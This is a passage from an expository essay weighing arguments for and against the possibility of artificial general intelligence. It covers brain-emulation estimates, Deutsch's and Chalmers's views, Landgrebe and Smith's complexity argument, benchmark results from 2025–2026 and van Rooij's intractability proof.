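"Before long" means within centuries, and the things that might stop people include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Chalmers avoids Searle's objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. He also points out that if the brain uses uncomputable processes, engineers could use them too, so AGI might be possible even if Deutsch's principle is false.

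The premise about capacity is the doubtful one. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kg, uses about 20 watts and contains about 86 billion neurons. Estimates of the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, range from about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing an emulation would need to run as fast as a real brain. Their estimates depend on how much detail the emulation has to include. The last column of the table compares them with El Capitan, an American supercomputer that performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and was the fastest on the standard list in 2024.

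| What the emulation tracks | Operations per second | Number of El Capitans |
|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | About 1 |
| Electrical activity along each neuron's branches | 10²² | 6,000 |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 6 million |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 6 × 10²⁴ |

Most of the experts Sandberg and Bostrom consulted at a workshop expected one of the first three levels to be enough. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith asked instead how much computing it takes to do what the brain does by any method. He thought that 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of one advanced AI chip, would more likely than not be enough.

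Running a simulation of a human brain may well be easier than finding out what to simulate. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai described a simulation with up to 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, running on about 14,000 graphics processors. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain, so they based the connections on magnetic resonance scans, which are far too coarse to show single neurons. Their network reproduced some of the patterns that appear in brain scans, but not a person's abilities.

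To get a real wiring diagram, researchers cut brain tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from one slice to the next. They finished mapping the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. Mammal brains are harder to map, and researchers have so far mapped only small pieces. In 2025 they published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 500 million synapses.

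A similar piece of human cortex, published in 2024, took up 1.4 million gigabytes. The volume of a whole brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so its images would require

$$1.4 \times 10^{15} \times 1.2 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{21}\ \text{bytes},$$

enough to fill 1.7 billion one-terabyte drives.

A wiring diagram also leaves out a lot, including how strongly each synapse acts and how the synapses change when the animal learns. Researchers have had the worm's diagram for forty years, and no simulation does everything the worm does. Results from the fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simulation from the fly's wiring diagram, using the same simple unit for every neuron. By activating the simulated neurons that taste sugar, they correctly identified neurons that a real fly needs to start feeding. So even a very crude copy of a brain can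 reproduce at least some of what the brain does.

Emulating a human brain is still out of reach in 2026. But the obstacles are the size of the task and ignorance of the details, and no law of nature prevents a coarse emulation. The argument from physics also doesn't require anyone to build one. It uses emulation to show that a program for general intelligence exists, and engineers can look for a quite different program that is easier to find.

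### Brains as existence proofs

In mathematics, an existence proof shows that something exists without necessarily showing how to find it. Every human brain is an existence proof for general intelligence. It consists of ordinary atoms, uses about as much power as a dim light bulb, and does in real time everything an AGI would have to do. So no law of physics forbids arranging matter in that way, whatever else prevents people from building an AGI.

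Chalmers also argues from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight or any intelligence of its own. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. Chalmers admits that evolution may have needed a very complicated history that nobody could repeat, or an enormous amount of luck.

The worry about luck is serious because the fact that humans exist doesn't show how likely intelligence was to evolve. Even if intelligence evolved on only one suitable planet in a billion billion, everyone who wondered about the odds would live on a planet where it had. Human intelligence therefore proves that evolution *can* produce intelligence, but it is little evidence of how difficult that was. The existence proof still holds, but the forecast is weaker.

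The human genome gives a rough idea of how much a designer would have to specify at the start. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each of which is one of four, so it holds

$$3.1 \times 10^{9} \times 2 = 6.2 \times 10^{9}$$

binary digits, or less than 800 megabytes. There are more than ten thousand synapses for each of those digits, so the genome can't list an adult's connections one by one. Growth and learning have to supply most of them. A critic can point out that a genome does nothing without a living cell to read it, just as the gardener with the burned table needed a seed. That is true, so 800 megabytes is an underestimate. Still, it suggests that a machine which learns could begin with a fairly small program, as Turing supposed when he proposed to educate a child machine. His own guess for the size of a program that could play the imitation game, about 10⁹ binary digits, was within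 a factor of ten of the genome.

The engineering view is most convincing when it combines four points: brains produce general intelligence, the known laws that govern their atoms are computable, nobody has an accepted proof that thinking isn't computable, and machines can learn skills that no one could program by hand. Anyone who holds that AGI is impossible in principle has to say which of these claims is false, or what else prevents it. But the claims don't show when AGI will arrive, and a program can exist and still be as hard to find as the secret key behind a bank's login codes. Chalmers warned that every route to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions that failed. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

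### Deutsch's skyscrapers

Deutsch is more confident than Chalmers that AGI is possible, but was much harsher about attempts to build it. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he wrote that AGI must be possible because computation is universal, but that the field had made no progress at all in six decades. In the full essay, he compared people who try to create an AGI without a detailed theory of it to builders who hope that a skyscraper will fly if it is tall enough.

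Deutsch held that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations by making guesses and criticising them, which is how the philosopher Karl Popper thought science works. In his view, adding speed, memory or skills doesn't bring a program closer to this ability, just as adding height doesn't bring a skyscraper closer to flying. He held that nobody understood the ability well enough to program it. He therefore denied, in a talk recorded as Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, that progress in AI is progress in AGI.

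In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch also rejects the usual method of setting a program a test and training it to pass. He argues that chess programs improved because their designers confined them more and more narrowly to moves that lead towards a fixed goal. But an AGI would have to be able to drop the goal, play for the most interesting position or invent another game. He had argued in 2012 that a programmer can't specify a new explanation in advance, because anyone who could would already have it.

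This last argument proves less than Deutsch wanted. A computer can check a proof that nobody has seen before, and a physicist can test a theory against measurements without having thought of the theory first. A fixed test can therefore reward results that are new to everyone, as the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 were. Deutsch has a better case about choosing which problems are worth solving, because nobody has a reliable test for that. Even there, he accepts that performance could change his mind. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that works out a quantum theory of gravity and can explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing evidence of general intelligence.

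Building AGI also probably doesn't require a theory of intelligence first. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot explained what limits their efficiency. Evolution produced intelligence without a theory of it. When Deutsch considers evolving AGIs from ape-like programs in a virtual world, he objects that the experiment would be deeply immoral because of the vast suffering it would cause, but he doesn't argue that it would fail.

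Deutsch thinks the missing idea may be a single one. Humans have general intelligence and chimpanzees don't, so he infers that the relatively few differences between their DNA must contain the secret. But a small change can complete a mechanism that also needs all its other parts, just as a car needs much more than its ignition key to run.

The skyscraper, like the table, illustrates the wrong method. Deutsch's comparison is more careful because he says what is missing and never doubts that people can build things that fly.

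### Verdicts that fell and verdicts that stood

Supporters of the engineering view often point out that experts have called many things impossible shortly before somebody did them. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued against practical flying machines, and the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. Newcomb's argument was partly about size. Doubling every dimension of a machine gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. His arithmetic was correct, but lift also grows with the square of the speed, so the larger machine only has to fly about 1.4 times as fast, and petrol engines were becoming light enough to make this possible.

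In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". He knew that experimenters who fired particles at nuclei nearly always missed, and used far more energy than they got back. In 1942 Enrico Fermi and his team in Chicago started a chain reaction, in which each uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others, so experimenters don't have to aim a particle at each nucleus. If every split causes two more, the eightieth round has 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, splits.

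In 1979 Francis Crick, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, wrote that it was no use asking for the impossible, such as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the way all its neurons were firing. Researchers have since recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and then mapped its wiring.

Other verdicts have lasted. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris decided to stop examining designs for perpetual motion machines and methods for trisecting angles. In the 1840s physicists established the conservation of energy, which means that no machine, whatever is inside it, can keep giving out more energy than it takes in. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no construction with a ruler and compasses can divide every angle into three equal parts.

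Newcomb and Rutherford reasoned from the methods they knew, but nature already had examples of what they thought people couldn't do. Birds fly, and the Sun runs on nuclear energy. Perpetual motion is ruled out by a physical law and trisection by a mathematical proof. Each covers every method of the relevant kind, including ones nobody has thought of, and nature offers no counterexample to either. AGI looks more like flight on both counts, because human brains already do what an AGI would have to do, and no accepted law or proof rules out a machine that does it. To put AGI in the same class as perpetual motion, Landgrebe and Smith would need a principle as general as the conservation of energy.

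A few famous cases are not a fair sample, because people remember the experts who were wrong and forget the many who correctly dismissed a hopeless invention. Flying is also only one of a bird's abilities, and aeroplanes still can't perch on a twig or feed themselves, whereas an AGI has to match a whole range of human abilities.

An impossibility proof rules out only the methods it covers. Wantzel proved that some angles can't be trisected with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but Archimedes had found a way to trisect angles with a marked ruler some two thousand years earlier. Similarly, a proof that no Turing machine could be an AGI would apply only to Turing machines.

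## From 2022: the argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that AGI is impossible in principle, like perpetual motion, because human intelligence comes from a complex system and mathematics cannot adequately model such systems. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, as *In Our Own Image* (2024) notes. A second edition followed in 2025, and they defended the argument again in October 2026.

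Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) condenses the book's argument into four steps:

1. To build an AGI, engineers must emulate in software the kind of system that produces human-level intelligence.
2. That system is complex and dynamic.
3. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate it.
4. So AGI is impossible, at least on computers.

Landgrebe and Smith say that artificial general intelligence is impossible for "a priori reasons of mathematics", not because of a shortage of data, hardware or brains. If they are right, they have supplied the premise missing from the comparison with the table. Computers run models, and a faster computer would not make an inadequate model adequate.

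### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith call a system a logic system if explicit equations capture its behaviour, as they do for a pendulum clock. In a complex system, parts come and go and affect one another in different ways, energy keeps flowing in from outside, and the same event can have different effects in different contexts. The system's phase space, the set of all the states it could be in, is also unstable. Chess has a stable phase space, since somebody could in principle list every legal position, but a family dinner doesn't, because a neighbour may drop in or a child may invent a word.

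According to *Why machines will still not rule the world*, all organisms and all of inanimate nature are complex. Yet astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, so a system can be complex in this sense and still be modelled well enough for a particular purpose.

Rapaport points out that the book's definition of complex systems makes step 2 much harder to establish. The book describes them as systems that nobody can model well enough to make predictions reliable enough for technology. This makes step 3 true almost by definition, but to know that the brain is complex in this sense, one would already have to know that nobody can model it that well.

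According to Astral Codex Ten, the book also makes a shorter argument that a program can only emulate logic systems, because whatever runs on a computer is a process of that computer, and the computer is a logic system. This confuses the machine that runs a model with the thing it models. A weather forecast runs on a very predictable machine, but it still models the weather, often well.

### Ergodicity and a gamble

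The formal part of the case rests on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if watching one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For a quantity *X*(*t*) that changes over time, this means

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X].$$

The left side is the average along a single history as it gets longer and longer, and the right side is the average over all possible histories. Someone who rolls a fair die for years will average about 3.5, and so will a stadium full of people who roll once each.

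The exact definition concerns sets of states that the process never enters or leaves. Let φ be the rule that moves the system one step forward, and let μ(*A*) be the probability that the system is in the set *A*. The process is ergodic if

$$\varphi^{-1}(A) = A \;\Rightarrow\; \mu(A) \in \{0, 1\},$$

so that every such set contains either practically everything or practically nothing. Suppose a bag holds two trick coins, one with two heads and one with two tails, and somebody draws one and keeps tossing it. "Has the two-headed coin" is a set that the process never leaves, and its probability is one half, so the process is not ergodic. Each person sees only heads or only tails, although half of all the tosses across many people are heads.

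Landgrebe and Smith borrow a more interesting example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average growth factor per round is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6 = 1.05,$$

which looks like a gain of 5%. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, so their wealth grows per round by a factor of

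$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949,$$

which is a loss of about 5%. Take four players who start with £100 each and between them get all four possible results of two tosses. They end up with £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible results is about £13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence. About 86% of players have less than they started with, and a few very lucky ones account for the high average.

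The gamble shows that an average over many cases can badly mislead someone about their own future. But it is easy to model, since two numbers and a fair coin describe it completely, and a few lines of code can simulate it. A program could even learn the rule from the records of a few hundred rounds. Although a player's wealth never stabilises, the multiplier in each round is ergodic, so the program would find that it is 1.5 about half the time and 0.6 otherwise.

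So a process can be non-ergodic without being hard to model. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. That is fair, but it means that non-ergodicity alone can't establish their conclusion. Some other feature, such as changing parts or shifting contexts, might make a brain or a conversation impossible to model, but Landgrebe and Smith have no theorem showing that these features rule out a good enough model.

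### Training risk and true risk

Landgrebe and Smith use ergodicity to argue that machines cannot learn from past data how to behave in the future. Suppose a model *f* gives an answer *f*(*x*) to each input *x*, and a function ℓ measures how wrong that answer is compared with the correct answer *y*. Training looks for a model with a low empirical risk, the average error on *n* examples:

$$R_{\text{train}} = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}.$$

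What users care about is the true risk, the expected error on the cases they will actually meet:

$$R_{\text{true}} = E_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right],$$

where 𝒟 is the probability distribution that produces those cases. If the training examples come from the same distribution, and there are enough of them for the kind of model in question, statisticians can prove that the two risks are probably close. If the new cases come from a different distribution, the proof no longer applies.

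For example, suppose an app for identifying mushrooms is wrong about 1% of British ones. Its owner goes abroad, where 90% of the mushrooms are like those at home and 10% belong to unfamiliar species. If the app's error rate on the unfamiliar ones is *e*, its overall error rate is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times e,$$

which could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. The British tests guarantee nothing about the new species, and it would be foolish to eat one on the app's advice. But the app might also get most of them right, if what it has learned about gills and stems still applies. The missing guarantee means that nobody knows *e* in advance. It doesn't mean that *e* is high.

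The inference from non-ergodic processes to misleading data is also weaker than it looks. Records of the gamble stay representative even though a player's wealth is non-ergodic, and a program trained only on summer photographs may fail in winter, however regular the seasons are. Landgrebe and Smith are right that human life keeps producing new situations, but that is a separate claim from non-ergodicity.

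No theorem guarantees that people will cope with new situations either. A British driver in France for the first time has no proof that twenty years of habits will carry over, and some don't. *Why machines will still not rule the world* says that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is what intelligence is. If so, the brain is a physical system that copes without a guarantee, so the lack of one can't be what stops a machine.

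### How people cope

Landgrebe and Smith can reply that brains don't work by running models. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs two arguments for this from their work. He calls the first the Coping Argument:

1. Computers cannot adequately model some complex systems.
2. People cope.
3. If our brains are computers, people cope if and only if they adequately model some of these systems in their surroundings.
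4. So our brains are not computers.

"Adequately" here means accurately enough to be reliable for the purpose. Simon accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but objects that "cope" has two meanings. If it means doing as well as someone who had adequate models of the complex systems around them, people don't cope. They can't tell whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. If coping only means getting by like this, people do cope, but a computer could use similar rules of thumb, so the third premise is false or at least unsupported.

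The Emulation Argument starts from the same premise and adds that our brains are complex systems of this kind. It concludes that no computer can emulate them faithfully enough, and that they are therefore not computers. Simon replies that copying one particular brain differs from making another thing of the same general type. A simulation can produce a typical hurricane even though nobody can predict exactly which houses a hurricane will hit next week. He also compares AGI to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer but still made music.

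Landgrebe and Smith replied that the Coping Argument was Simon's, not theirs, and agreed that it was flawed. But in their 2026 paper they still hold that acting intelligently in an open-ended environment requires models that nobody will ever have, so they need to explain why a machine would need such models when people don't.

Rapaport makes a similar point about self-driving cars. The book demands that they be as reliable as a mathematical proof, and says that nobody can achieve this with complex systems. Human drivers aren't that reliable either, and Rapaport argues that the test should be whether self-driving cars have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers do. He adds that a useful model has to leave things out. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would be overwhelmed by information that doesn't help to fly the balloon.

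Landgrebe and Smith deny that their argument requires perfect emulation. They say that nobody has any idea how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness, even the intelligence of a foraging parrot that solves a new problem at the first attempt. This is a better position than the one Rapaport criticised, but it is still what he calls an "Epistemic Cannot". They write in their book that a solution through new mathematics would take a discovery even more far-reaching than the calculus, and that leading physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg have ruled this out. Rapaport objects that the physicists' opinions are not a proof.

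Engineers also don't always need an exact model of what they build. They trained language models to converse without a mathematical theory of conversation. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the book's arguments are stronger against formally guaranteeing that an AGI would be safe than against building one.

In their objections to Deutsch's principle, Landgrebe and Smith accept that simulating a brain may be possible in principle, and rely instead on the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. They also say they don't think the human mind can create the required mathematics, even with machine learning. Both are claims about what people can find out. They might be true, but they are much weaker than the claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. Solving the halting problem, by contrast, is mathematically impossible, because no program that does it can exist, whatever people are able to find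 out.

### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, reach a similar conclusion from biology. They use the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" for anything in an agent's surroundings that helps or hinders its goals. A step, for example, affords climbing. They argue that general intelligence depends on discovering new affordances, as when somebody stops a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape. Their case against machines has four steps:

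1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. A screwdriver tightens screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window.
2. Nobody can deduce one use from another. The fact that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't imply that its corners can crack coconuts.
3. A program can only combine and draw deductions from the categories that its designers gave it, whether explicitly or implicitly.
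4. So no program can discover a truly new use, and no Turing machine can be an AGI.

In their view, giving a robot cameras and arms would not solve the problem. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block available. By moving around at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp. But it couldn't know that these properties matter to the task and that the block's ability to move left doesn't. If the task required several such discoveries, the robot would need luck for each one. This is the problem of relevance that Dreyfus and Fodor raised.

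The third step is the weakest. A program doesn't need a list of uses if it can describe objects in enough detail to work out their uses. The 26 letters of the alphabet are older than the engine block, but people can use them to describe any use of one, including uses nobody has thought of yet. Likewise, a camera with a fixed number of pixels can film somebody using an object in a new way, and the human eye also has a limited number of light-sensitive cells.

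In 2019 OpenAI trained simulated players to play hide-and-seek in a world of walls, ramps and boxes. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the hiders' walls. The researchers had not known the simulation allowed this. Roli and colleagues would say that the trick was already implicit in the simulation's rules. But by that standard no human discovery would be new either, since cracking coconuts on an engine block was already implicit in the laws of physics.

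They also argue that a program's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, whereas an organism acts from its own internal history. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that a language model has plenty of internal history in the numbers it learned during training. This seems right, since two models with different training can answer the same question differently, just as two people can.

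Their last reason is that only living things, which maintain and repair themselves, have goals of their own. Neural networks may find patterns that nobody specified, but people still choose what counts as success. Even if that is true of every machine, it doesn't obviously limit what machines can do, since many people do excellent work towards goals that an employer chose. Roli and colleagues limit their conclusion to algorithms and leave open whether engineers could build an AGI from living cells.

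### Problems that models have not seen

Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that evaluations with constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material", where a token is a word or part of a word. Taken literally, the prediction is already false. If a writer has only ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10³⁰ possible messages of thirty words, while the training text of a large language model contains roughly 10¹³ words. Nearly every message of that length is therefore new to the model, and chatbots answer such messages all the time. The prediction is more interesting if it is about new *kinds* of problem.

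A test called SWE-bench shows how hard it is to know which problems are new to a model. It has 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model has to change the code so that it passes the project's own tests. The best models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world*, OpenAI's staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that these solutions had been in their training data.

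The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, which alone make up 16% of the full set of 500. The percentage doesn't apply to the whole set because OpenAI had picked out the problems that gave a model trouble. The two faults also distort scores in opposite directions, since remembering solutions raises a model's score and the faulty tests that rejected correct solutions lower it.

A successor, SWE-bench Pro, has longer and harder problems and is designed to keep them out of training data. When it came out in 2025, leading models solved about 23% of them, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith find this gap striking, though they acknowledge that some of it comes from the greater difficulty. In April 2026, however, Anthropic reported about 78% for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Some of that rise may come from better testing set-ups, or from models having seen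 the public problems. But if models failed in 2025 because no machine can handle unfamiliar code, it is hard to see why they improved so much within a year.

Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that the faults in these tests prove their thesis. They write that an unreliable test can't show whether an ability is present. A better test of their prediction would be a problem whose answer no one knew, so that it could not have been in any training data.

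### The theorems of 2026

Mathematics provided several such problems in 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed both this proof and a shorter version of 76,000 lines in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

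Alpöge did more than pose the question. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Other people had stated the conjecture, developed the theory around it over more than 150 years, and designed Lean.

The division of labour was different in other results that autumn. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) describes the first Navier–Stokes proof and the dispute about it. The other results in the table come from accounts by the mathematician Terence Tao, the computer scientist Andreas Maier and the outlet Radar Digital.

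| Result | Part played by AI | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|
| The equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force (September) | About 10,000 OpenAI agents found the proof in 88 hours | Disputed. Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work |
| The same without an outside force (November) | Heavy assistance | Buckmaster and Alpöge produced the proof with that assistance |
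| The exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (November) | OpenAI's AI generated the proof | Outside researchers re-proved the faster method, which is half of the result |
| One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory (December) | A team of Google DeepMind's agents did the work | The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them |

None of these proofs existed when the models were trained. Their training data certainly covered many of the techniques, but every mathematician who proves something new has also learned techniques from earlier work. So the prediction that machines can't cope with what is absent from their training has failed, at least in mathematics, even though people helped with several of the proofs.

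The results also count against Roli and colleagues, who follow Penrose in holding that mathematical insight is not algorithmic. They quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, comparing research to stumbling around a dark room until you find the light switch, then moving on to the next dark room. Alpöge may have had some of the insights for the Riemann hypothesis. But if Claude far outpaced Alpöge near the end, it must have had some too, and Claude runs on ordinary computers.

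Landgrebe and Smith can reasonably reply that mathematics is the most favourable case for a machine. Lean's rules don't change, and it rejects a wrong step at once. Calming a frightened child or answering a heckler offers neither fixed rules nor an immediate check on each step, so the theorems don't refute their claim about open-ended surroundings. But in making this reply they concede that machines can find things nobody knew, and their argument then depends on how far people's surroundings differ from a proof checker.

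### Longer and messier work

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks closer to ordinary work, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The human times come from professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs, and models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

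The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Repeating a memorised answer isn't enough to finish a task that would take a person more than three working days. The model has to notice its own mistakes and deal with unexpected results, which is a modest form of coping.

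Lee (2026) pointed out in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that these tasks still have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. In a separate report, described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR warned that an index of easily checked tasks might exaggerate the real improvement.

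Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it does. According to Naam, data from inside OpenAI and Google show that real work is far messier than the test tasks, that models manage much shorter stretches of it, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates of how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own:

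| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. These figures are much less impressive than a horizon of 27 hours, and they support Landgrebe and Smith's suspicion that success on tidy tests overstates what models can do elsewhere.

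But the argument from complexity implies that machines will never do such work as well as people, however much they improve at tidier tasks. If so, success rates should level off well below what people achieve. Between March and October 2026, the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled and the rate on the longer ones nearly tripled.

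## From 2024: proposed proofs that general intelligence cannot be learned from data

Landgrebe and Smith called AGI mathematically impossible but had no theorem to show it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offered one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, which means that a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle. But they claim to have proved that nobody can find such a program by training a machine on data, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time.

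### Problems that grow out of reach

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. The table is for a computer that performs a billion steps per second. In the middle column, the number of steps is the cube of the problem's size. In the last column, the number doubles each time the size goes up by one.

| Size of the problem | Time if the steps grow as *n*³ | Time if the steps grow as 2ⁿ |
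|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millionth of a second | 1 millionth of a second |
| 30 | 27 millionths of a second | 1 second |
| 50 | 125 millionths of a second | 13 days |
| 70 | 343 millionths of a second | 37,000 years |
| 100 | 1 thousandth of a second | 40 trillion years |

A problem counts as tractable if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the cube. Computer scientists call this class of problems P. If the number of steps instead doubles with each unit added to the problem's size, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem only about ten units bigger in the same time.

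The class NP contains problems whose answers are easy to check, whether or not they are easy to find. Suppose 100 wedding guests have to sit at three large tables, and some pairs refuse to sit together. Anyone can check a finished seating plan in a few minutes, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a plan for every list of such pairs. The problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), people could then solve enormous sudoku puzzles, plan the world's shipping routes and break state-of-the-art encryption.

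Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP). In a 2019 poll by William Gasarch, 88% agreed. Nobody had proved it by June 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) raised the question of whether AI-generated proofs would change that. Van Rooij's theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption, that fast methods which make random choices can't solve these problems either.

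NP-hardness is about a problem's worst cases. If only five pairs of guests have quarrelled, a seating plan is easy to find. With two tables instead of three, a simple procedure works for every wedding. You seat one guest, put everyone who refuses to sit with her at the other table, put everyone who refuses to sit with *them* at her table, and so on. If two people who have quarrelled end up at the same table, no plan exists.

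### Dr Ingenia's task

The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a human. Van Rooij and colleagues give her ideal conditions, so real engineers' task can only be harder. She can use any training method, including those not yet invented. Each item in her data pairs a situation with something a person did in it, with no errors or irrelevant details. She also knows that a good enough program exists and that it fits in her computer's memory.

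She has to meet only a very low standard. Let *n* be the number of binary digits it takes to describe a situation *s*, *B* the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>s</sub> the set of behaviours that people might show in that situation. If *A*(*s*) is what her program does, she needs

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n),$$

where 𝒟 is the distribution that produces the data. The fraction on the right is how often a program that behaved at random would happen to do something human-like. The extra amount ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Suppose people might respond in 4 of 16 possible ways. Random behaviour is then human-like 25% of the time, and with situations of 100 digits and ε(*n*) = 1/*n*², a program would pass by being human-like 25.01% of the time. Her training method may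 even fail in most attempts, provided its chance of success isn't negligible.

To prove that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle about a box that produces pairs, each made up of a string of binary digits and a single digit, 0 or 1. Either some small, fast program can always work out the single digit from the string, or no small program can do so noticeably more often than by tossing a coin. The puzzle is to tell which kind of box it is. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two kinds are so different.

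Now suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast training method that meets her standard. She could use it on the puzzle as follows:

1. She treats the strings from the box as situations and the single digits as behaviours.
2. She trains a program on pairs from the box, and repeats this several times.
3. She tests each program on fresh pairs and keeps the best one.
4. If it beats a coin toss, she answers that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, she answers that no small program can beat a coin toss.

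This would solve the puzzle quickly and almost always correctly. Since the puzzle is intractable, her training method can't exist. This kind of argument, called a reduction, is the usual way to show that a problem is hard.

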